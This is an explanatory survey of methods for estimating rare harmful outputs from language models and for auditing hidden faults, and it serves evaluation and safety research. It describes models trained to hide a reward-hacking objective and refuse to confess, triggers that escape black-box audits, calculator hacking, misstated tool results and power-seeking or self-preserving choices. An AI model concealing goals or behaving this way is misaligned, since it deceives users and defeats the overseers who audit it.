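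A model often has a small chance of giving a harmful answer to a request it usually handles safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The model that judged the answers may have wrongly flagged some of them as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless, although Olmo's lower figure suggests that this judge made such mistakes less often.

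### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast what will happen across far more queries than an evaluator can test. They begin by estimating each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer to that query shows the behaviour. They convert each probability p to a score:

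s = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores: the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for s gives the score that the worst of n queries should reach. Converting that score back gives the query's elicitation probability.

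In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1% have elicitation probabilities above one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst 0.1% above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by another third gives 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and repeating the step gives 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. The test would probably have produced no failures, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will elicit the failure about once in 60 attempts.

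The same line predicts the chance of at least one failure in n uses. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be high even when every probability is low.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude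 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous in an audit than forecasting too high.

To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, instead of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error for the worst system prompt was only about 15%, though such choices may not match what the model does in open-ended tasks.

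The largest deployments they simulated were about 1,000 times the size of the test set. Going from 1,000 tests to ten million daily uses would extend the line ten times further. They expect it to hold, but checking would require millions or billions of queries.

The forecast also depends on the test queries coming from the same distribution as real users' queries, and on the test reaching far enough into the tail for the straight line to apply. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains an unusual phrasing that always defeats the safeguards. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, in which case the ten highest scores provide no information about that phrasing. Because the fit uses only ten points, it can also vary considerably between test sets.

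### Sampling from a model altered to fail more often

Extrapolation requires an elicitation probability for each test query, and measuring a probability of one in a million by drawing answers takes millions of answers. Importance sampling can reduce that number. The evaluator draws answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then gives each harmful answer a weight that corrects for the alteration:

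weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers drawn.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer one time in a million and the altered model one time in ten. Of 1,000 answers from the altered model, about 100 are harmful. If the alteration has made every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.1, or 0.00001. The weights add up to about 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 answers gives about one in a million, the original model's rate. An evaluator would have to draw about 100 million answers from the original model to see as many harmful ones.

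Suppose the model has a second way of failing that the alteration doesn't affect. It might answer the request directly one time in a million and answer it inside a piece of fiction nine times in a million. The true failure probability is then one in 100,000. The altered model gives direct answers 10% of the time and still gives fictional ones nine times in a million.

In 99 runs out of 100, none of the 1,000 answers is fictional, so the estimate is about one in a million, a tenth of the true figure. In the remaining run, a single fictional answer appears with a weight of 1 and pushes the estimate to about one in 1,000, which is 100 times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is exactly right, but an auditor who runs it once will almost certainly get a figure ten times too low.

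An auditor couldn't tell from a typical run that the sample is missing a way of failing. The run produces plenty of harmful answers with similar weights, and repeating it gives nearly the same estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* why the usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, doesn't solve the problem. It measures how evenly the weight is spread over the failures in the sample, so it can look excellent even when a missing way of failing makes the true error arbitrarily large.

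They also show that the best altered model raises the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor, so making failures common is not enough. In the example, an auditor who wanted a standard error of 10% would need about nine million answers from the altered model, compared with ten million from the original.

If the altered model could never give a fictional answer, no number of draws would correct the estimate. Angell and colleagues avoid this by mixing the original model's token probabilities into those of the altered model, so that every answer remains possible. This protection is weak because an answer can still be extremely unlikely. If the two models are mixed equally, a 20-token answer is guaranteed to keep only about a millionth of its original probability.

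An experiment with a small story-writing model produced the same kind of error. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used the method of Angell and colleagues to estimate how often the model's stories exceeded a high toxicity threshold, and the estimate came within about 3% of the reference value. When they reused the same samples for a lower threshold, the estimate was 58% too low, because the altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories and left out many of the milder ones. An evaluator who changes the definition of harm can alter the model again to match, but it is harder to correct for harmful answers that nobody thought of when choosing the alteration.

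### How well the 2026 methods worked

Angell and colleagues altered their models by activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. They drew 1,000 answers to each request from the altered model and compared the resulting estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary answers from the original. The estimates generally agreed, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also tested the method on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on invented facts, using 20 questions for each.

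The comparison on harmful requests excluded requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. It therefore supports the method only down to probabilities of roughly one in 10,000, but some published estimates are far smaller. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was five in a trillion. A harmless-looking rewording raised the estimate to 0.15%, about 300 million times as much, so the first figure, even if accurate, applies only to the original wording.

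To check much rarer events, Yang and colleagues chose ones whose probabilities they could also calculate another way. Most of their events were the appearance of a particular token in a passage of up to 50 tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to that token coming next, and adding up these probabilities gives a precise reference value even if the token never appears. They tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 128 answers from the altered model usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 of the reference value.

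Importance sampling had a smaller advantage over ordinary sampling for events that can happen in more ways. It needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples when three words had to appear in a fixed order, but at most 196 times fewer when they could appear in any order. A harmful answer can take far more forms than three words can, and its true rate can't be calculated by simply adding up token probabilities.

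Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often a random input would make a small model choose a particular next token, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned an estimate of zero. An older method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent, tended to overestimate the probabilities.

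Their own method, a form of splitting, breaks a rare event into stages. For example, it treats a one-in-a-million event as six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of leading to the next. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were much too low because the method relies on an approximate description of the model's internal activity. It did as well as or better than the older method when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the older method did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. An auditor trying to rule out a danger should usually penalise underestimates heavily, because an underestimate can lead to a release, while an overestimate leads to more testing.

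The models had only one, two or four layers, so it was practical to run them on about 4.3 billion random inputs to obtain reference values. An event with a probability of one in a billion would still occur only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value is uncertain by about 50%.

Liu and colleagues' method leaves the model unaltered. It starts many answers, pauses them at intervals, and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then makes more copies of those that seem more likely to fail, drops some of the others, and adjusts each answer's weight in the estimate to compensate. If 2 of 100 equally weighted answers seem more likely to fail, they carry 2% of the total weight. The method might replace them with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.04%. If five of those copies end in failure and nothing else does, the estimated failure rate is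 0.2%.

This procedure is unbiased however the answers are sorted, but poor sorting makes a single run useless. On a story prompt with a toxicity rate of about one in 80,000, random sorting gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Sorting by the model's internal activity and later by the toxicity score reduced this to 3%. With this sorting, the average estimate was within about 4% of the reference value, but individual runs varied by more than the size of the estimate. The method was calculated to be only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

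On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, its average errors were 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the steering method. Those failures had probabilities of 0.25% to 3.8%, so a few hundred or a few thousand ordinary tests would have found them.

### Proven bounds

An estimate of a failure rate can be too low if some kinds of failure never appeared in the sample. A sound upper bound avoids this problem by counting every possibility that the calculation has not yet resolved as a potential failure. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes such bounds for a language model's answers to a given prompt.

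The program builds a tree of possible answers, starting with the most probable tokens. It reads the exact probability of each branch from the model and uses a fixed rule to classify each completed answer as acceptable or a violation. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a combined probability of 90%, and the violations 3%. The remaining 7% is unresolved, so the violation rate for that prompt is between 3% and 10%. Further computation can narrow this range but cannot invalidate the earlier bounds.

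A program must be able to apply the rule to every answer in the same way. Wadhwa and colleagues used three rules: whether an answer contained an email address from a list of 3,294, whether code matched known insecure patterns, and whether a classifier gave the text a toxicity score of at least 0.5. For toxicity, the bound applies to the classifier's scores, so harmful text that the classifier misses counts as acceptable.

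The tests covered five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters and limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counted as safe if the program could prove that at most 10% of the model's answers would break the rule. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, 142 of the 300 prompts met that standard, 54 were provably above 10%, and 104 remained undecided. On average, 22% of the probability was unresolved. The tree grows very quickly as answers get longer, so the program can discard about 1% of the probability at a single step. The discarded probability then counts as a possible violation. Proving a rate below one in a million would therefore take different settings and much more computation, except for prompts where the model's answer is almost certain.

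A proof about one prompt doesn't cover other prompts. To generalize, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random and apply a Clopper-Pearson interval. By the same reasoning, if an auditor draws n prompts at random and proves a violation rate of at most e for every one, the overall rate is at most about e + 3/n at 95% confidence. With 300 prompts and a limit of 10% for each, the overall limit is about 11%. Ruling out an overall rate of one in a million would take more than three million prompts, unless the auditor could list every prompt that matters.

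### From "probably rare" to "ruled out"

The rarest events with reliable reference values come from the smallest models, as the table shows.

| Method | Models tested | Rarest failures checked | What a low result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | The worst of up to 90,000 queries | Probably rare, if use resembles the test |
| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Llama, Qwen and Olmo models with 1–8 billion parameters, and Phi-4 | Harmful answers, about 1 in 10,000 | Probably rare for that wording |
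| Importance sampling with altered weights (Yang and colleagues) | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | Chosen tokens, about 1 in a billion | Probably rare, if the altered model covers every way of failing |
| Splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | One to four layers | Chosen tokens, about 1 in a billion | Probably rare for those inputs |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | 33 million to 8 billion parameters | Toxic stories, about 1 in 80,000, on the smallest model | Probably rare for that prompt |
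| Verification (Wadhwa and colleagues) | 4–70 billion parameters | Rule violations, with a proven limit of 10% | Ruled out above the proven limit, for that prompt and rule |

An auditor can test for failures that an altered model has missed by drawing some answers from the original, but this brings back the limit that importance sampling was meant to avoid. If 3,000 such answers contain no failure, the missed failures have a combined probability of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. An importance-sampling estimate of one in a billion doesn't lower that bound. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the auditor needs a separate reason to believe that the altered model covers every way of failing. Full coverage is plausible when the failure is the appearance of a particular word, but much harder to defend when it is harmful advice in general.

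Long tasks make the problem worse. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the original and altered models compound. If the ratio is 1.1 at each step, the weight reaches about 117 after 50 tokens and about 10⁴¹ after 1,000. None of these experiments covered agents that work for hours with software tools, whose failures are among those developers most need to rule out.

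The methods can give firmer evidence that a failure is too common. Once an evaluator has found a harmful answer to a prompt, the original model's failure rate on that prompt must be at least its probability of giving that exact answer. If that probability is one in 100,000, the evaluator has ruled out the claim that the model fails on that prompt less than once in a million times.

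## Whether the tests cover the conditions of use

Every bound and estimate so far applies to the mix of inputs that the auditor sampled from. Users supply a different mix, and they run the system with tools and settings that the auditor may never have tried. These inputs, tools and settings are the conditions of use, and applying a test result to them requires a further assumption.

Suppose a system gives a harmful answer whenever a request includes a spreadsheet, and never otherwise. One request in 100,000 in the auditor's test set has a spreadsheet, so a run of 520 tests has a 99.5% chance of producing no harmful answers. The auditor then reports an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. That bound is correct for the test set, where the true harm rate is 0.001%, but in an office where half of all requests include a spreadsheet, the harm rate is 50%.

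Kaur makes the same argument in general terms. However many tests an auditor runs, the system could fail only on a group of inputs that is almost absent from the test set but makes up nearly all of real use. A test run with no failures therefore puts no upper bound on the harm rate in use unless the auditor assumes some link between the mix of inputs in the tests and the mix in use.

One possible assumption is that no kind of input is more than, for example, ten times as common in use as in testing. The harm rate in use is then at most ten times the rate in testing, so the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. In the spreadsheet example the ratio is 50,000, which puts the bound above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

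The auditor could instead estimate how much of real use the tests leave out. If the tests match a share c of real use, and the rest consists of inputs that they never include, then

harm rate in use ≤ c × (bound from the tests) + (1 − c)

The upper bound on the failure rate must include the entire untested share of use, because the system might always fail there. If the tests cover 90% of use, the bound of 0.57% rises to 10.5%. If they cover 99%, it rises to about 1.6%, and running ten times as many tests without a failure would only lower that to about 1.1%.

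### Srivastava's lower bounds

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong an auditor can be when they see only a system's inputs and outputs. In this analysis, the unsafe system's answers are indistinguishable from a safe system's except on a set of inputs called the trigger. Trigger inputs occur with probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in use. This doesn't require deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that engineers tested on very few snowy roads but whose owner drives only where it snows.

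The first theorem concerns a passive auditor, who draws m tests at random from the test mix and then estimates the average harm in use. The proof compares a safe system with one that has the trigger. If the trigger raises the expected harm of a single use by L, the two systems' average harm in use differs by at least δL. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test includes the trigger and the auditor sees the same results from both systems. The auditor then has to guess. Half the time, on average over the two systems, the estimate is closer to the wrong system's value, which makes it wrong by at least half the gap. So for at least one of the systems,

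average error ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

If a trigger appears in one of 100,000 test inputs, 10,000 tests miss it 90% of the time. Suppose it also appears in a tenth of real uses and always causes harm, so that δ is 0.1 and L is 1. The auditor's average error is then at least 2.3 percentage points for at least one of the two systems. A slightly sharper argument doubles this bound, because when the two systems give identical test results, any number the auditor reports has errors for the two systems that add up to at least ten percentage points.

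By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests put an upper bound of 0.03% on the harm rate for the test mix, but the harm rate in use is more than 300 times as high. The clean run is also weak evidence against the trigger, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90, or 0.14 bits. It would take about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

In the second theorem the auditor is adaptive, choosing each input in the light of earlier answers and looking outside the test mix if that seems useful. Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so every input has the same probability ε of belonging to it, however the auditor chose it. The chance of finding the trigger in m attempts is at most mε, or 10% in the example, and

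average error ≥ (εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

This result is much weaker than the first. A randomly scattered trigger is, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the guaranteed error in the example is only about two in a million. An auditor who ran no tests and reported no harm would be wrong by one in 100,000 on average. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an adaptive auditor would miss a trigger that is rare in testing but common in use.

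Srivastava acknowledges this and uses cryptography to construct a trigger of that kind. An input causes harm only if one half solves a puzzle posed by the other half, and only the people who supply the inputs in use have the key to these puzzles. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no auditor with realistic computing power could find a harmful input. But in this construction every input in use is harmful, so a single input taken from use would expose the fault.

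All three results are worst cases. They show such systems are possible, but Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. An auditor with good reason to believe that only one system in 1,000 has the trigger in the example could report zero harm and be wrong by 0.01 percentage points on average. The paper is a single-author preprint, and one of its later proofs still contains abandoned steps, but a reader can check the first theorem by hand.

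### Knowledge that escapes the bound

Knowing what might trigger a failure helps an auditor most. If snow might be a trigger, 300 snowy test drives without a failure put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in snow. If only one drive in 100,000 were snowy, random sampling would take about 30 million drives to include 300 snowy ones.

Testing on a random sample of real inputs also removes the problem, because the trigger is then as common in testing as in use. So does designing the system so that it cannot respond to the trigger. For example, a system that cannot learn the date cannot behave differently after a certain day. Even tests that miss the trigger provide some evidence if the unsafe system's ordinary answers differ slightly from a safe system's. An auditor with access to the system's internals can also inspect those.

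None of this helps with a trigger that nobody has thought of, in a kind of use that nobody has sampled.

### How far tests differ from use

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity in two ways, by the words the prompts shared and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. The average similarity was 0.18 or 0.19 among prompts within the test sets, depending on the method, and about 0.06 between test prompts and real queries.

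This is good evidence that the test sets don't represent ordinary use, but nobody designed them to. A collection of only harmful requests would look unlike everyday conversation even if it matched real attacks perfectly. Kaur acknowledges that her comparison doesn't measure the distance to what attackers type, and she knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would make this possible. Two other distance measures also complicate her claim that the test sets occupy one narrow region, since they put AdvBench and HarmBench about as far from each other as from the real queries.

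The software around a model can also change the result. Developers often wrap a model in a scaffold, a program that breaks tasks into steps, calls tools or combines the answers of several copies of the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 runs of six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds. Two of the three scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

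Much of that drop may have occurred because the scaffold usually removed the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question, so the copies of the model working on the parts answered an open question instead. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing only the format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open ones.

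The effect also differed greatly between models, which the averages do not show. On a sycophancy benchmark, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software, but reports that the scaffold's overall effect remains when Opus is left out. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals, so the size of the effect on more dangerous behaviour is unknown.

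A scaffold that makes little difference on average can still invalidate a tight bound. An auditor can't apply a bound of 0.57% from one set-up to another just because the two differ by less than two percentage points, because the second could have a harm rate of more than 2.5%. Developers sometimes acknowledge that their tests don't match the conditions of use. In its system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI published results from conversational tests but said it did not believe they reflected real-world risk for that model.

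### Estimating failures of a kind not yet seen

Even when the test mix matches real use, the tests may not have revealed every kind of failure. The Good-Turing rule estimates how much remains. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park. The rule is

chance that the next test shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of tests

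If 2,000 tests produce 12 failure types seen exactly once, the next test has about a 0.6% chance of showing a new type. This estimate comes from treating each test in turn as if it came after the other 1,999. The test would show a new failure type only if none of the others had shown that type, which is true of 12 of the 2,000 tests.

The estimate covers all unseen failure types together, so 0.6% could be one type that occurs once in 170 uses or 600 types that each occur once in 100,000. It doesn't measure how serious they are. It also depends on how the evaluator sorts failures into types. If 2,000 tests produce 40 failures, the estimate is 2% when the evaluator treats each failure as its own type, and zero when the evaluator groups them into three broad types that each occur several times.

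Even when the estimate is small, the true value can be higher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which adapts the rule to facts in a model's training data, gives a formula for the largest error at a stated confidence. With 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, the estimate could be off by up to about 11 percentage points in either direction. This limit holds for every possible distribution of types, so the actual error will usually be much smaller.

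An evaluator can get a tighter bound by splitting the 2,000 tests in half. The first 1,000 provide a list of known failure types, and the second 1,000 show how often a test produces a type that isn't on the list. If six of them do, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on the chance that a test produces an unlisted type. The bound still holds after all 2,000 tests, because seeing more types can only lower the chance that the next test produces a new one.

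Marcel Böhme brought this reasoning to software testing in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), which compares a tester looking for bugs to a biologist recording species. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), Li, Hays and colleagues point out that software testers usually want to cover all possible inputs and outputs evenly, while the aim for an AI system is to cover what users will actually do.

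Li and colleagues developed a bound that a developer can check after every test, and testing can stop once the bound is low enough. Like the adaptive audits of Zhou and colleagues, it relies on betting. The developer bets against the claim that new failure types are still common, and loses money whenever a new type appears.

However, the chance of finding a new type falls during testing, because each discovery leaves less to discover. A claim that the chance is at least 1% may be true at the start and false later, and a bet against the claim that began at the start would still carry its early losses. The method therefore starts a new bet at every test and combines the bets. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it gave tighter bounds than a standard Good-Turing bound, even one that is valid only when the developer fixes the number of tests in advance. It can also handle a test mix that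 differs from real use, if the developer knows how the two differ.

Evaluators can apply the same rule to inputs. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses it to estimate the share of a machine-learning system's use that occurs in situations with too little data. For example, if an auditor sorts 2,000 real requests by kind and 40 of them are each the only one of their kind, about 2% of future requests will be of a kind missing from the sample. Even if tests ruled out every failure on the kinds in the sample, the harm rate in use could be about 2%.

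### Replaying real conversations

Developers have a large sample of real use in their records of conversations with earlier models. OpenAI researchers described a way to test new models on such records in December 2025, and OpenAI included a pilot of the method in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurately the method forecast misbehaviour after release. The researchers took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses. After release, the same grader counted them in conversations with the new model.

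Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in use. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI also tracks some kinds of prohibited content with deliberately difficult prompts. For those kinds, replay got the direction right for 12 of 13 changes of that size, while the difficult prompts got it right for 7.

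The table shows six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
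| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest error, in the last row, is for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common in use as forecast. The five forecasts for GPT-5.4 that were wrong by more than a factor of two were all too low, which is more dangerous than being too high when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

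Over all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. They did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. The test also relied on predictions revised after the release. Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved their method and registered revised ones on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

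Most of the largest forecast errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product. When Williams and colleagues removed these differences, the forecasts were off by at most a factor of about 2.5. Because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the later counts, comparing them can't reveal harm that the grader fails to recognise.

Replay can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They concluded that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses. A kind that common would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If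 there were up to ten such kinds, the chance of missing any of them would be at most about 5%, assuming the audit always notices a kind that appears at least ten times.

A million replayed conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. The sample also leaves out business accounts, use through other companies' software, and conversations with attached files, so it would have missed the spreadsheet fault. Old conversations can't show what people will ask of a more capable model or one with new tools, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after such a change.

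Long agent tasks are harder to replay because each step depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past tool responses, among other aids, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids the figure was 11.6%. Realistic records don't guarantee accurate forecasts, and the employees' work may not resemble that of the company's customers.

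Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to forecast how often models would misbehave. With about 100,000 conversations, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate in use. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

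## Whether an audit would have found the problem

Even when the tests match the conditions of use, the auditor can miss a fault. Finding nothing after a day's work is good evidence that a fault is absent if a day's work usually uncovers that kind of fault, but otherwise it is almost no evidence. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how often the audit detects the fault when it is present and how often it flags an acceptable system.

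Kaur extends her formula for prompts to whole audits. If q₁ is the hit rate and q₀ the false-alarm rate, then n independent audits that all come out clean provide

weight of evidence for safety = n × |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]| bits

If an audit has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, one clean result provides 3.17 bits of evidence and cuts the odds of a fault to a ninth. Getting as much evidence from a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers, if the unsafe system failed once in 1,000 uses and the safe one half as often. If the audit's hit rate stays at 0.9 but its false-alarm rate is 0.85, a clean result provides only 0.58 bits and cuts the odds by a third, because an acceptable system passes only 15% of the time and a faulty one passes 10% of the time. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them.

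An auditor who knows only the hit rate can still calculate the most evidence a clean result could provide, because the false-alarm rate can't be below zero. With a hit rate of 50%, the maximum is one bit. Kaur points out that an upper bound on the false-alarm rate similarly gives a cautious estimate.

The n in the formula counts complete audits. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, has run one trial, because 0.9 is the chance that the whole campaign finds the fault. Treating each prompt as a separate trial would inflate 3.17 bits to 317. The prompts also tend to fail together, since a tester with the wrong idea about where the fault lies may base all hundred on that idea. For a second trial, Kaur requires a fresh start with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

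### Measuring a hit rate with planted faults

To measure a hit rate, researchers need a positive control, a system they know has the fault. They usually make one by training a fault into an ordinary model, then ask people who don't know what the fault is to look for it. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the faults.

The best-known exercise of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They gave a model a reward-hacking objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and had four teams investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

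Three successes in four attempts is a hit rate of 75%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 99%. The exercise included no fault-free models, so we can't estimate a false-alarm rate from it. If we assume a false-alarm rate of 5% and a hit rate of 75%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.95, or 0.26, which is 1.9 bits of evidence against a problem. With a hit rate of 19%, the ratio would be 0.85, or 0.24 bits.

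Narrowing the interval takes many more trials. To show with 95% confidence that an audit has a hit rate of at least 95%, researchers would have to plant 59 faults, and the audit would have to find them all. Human teams can't easily run that many trials, because expert auditors are scarce and no one can repeat a trial after learning the answer.

Researchers can have AI agents repeat an audit from scratch as often as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent working alone solved the game of Marks and colleagues 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a search of the model's training data were key to success. Another agent, designed to look broadly for bad behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours,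 but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic used the original game to develop its agents, so their scores on it may be a poor guide to their performance elsewhere.

### How the hit rate varies with the tool and the fault

AuditBench makes such measurements on a larger scale. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, covering 14 planted behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

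Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on example conversations that displayed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker method based on examples of good concealment or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. Without this training, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts. The stronger method reduced that to about 2%.

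The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended each investigation with up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write a wide variety of text openings, which the audited model continued outside its usual chat format. A tool that adjusted the audited model's internals to encourage honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the adjusted models often claimed faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

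How the researchers trained in the fault mattered even more. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. On the latter models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The table uses these hit rates to show how much evidence an audit result provides. The false-alarm rate of 5% is an assumption, because all 56 models have a planted fault and there were no fault-free models to measure it on. The last column shows the probability of a fault after a clean result, if it was 10% before the audit.

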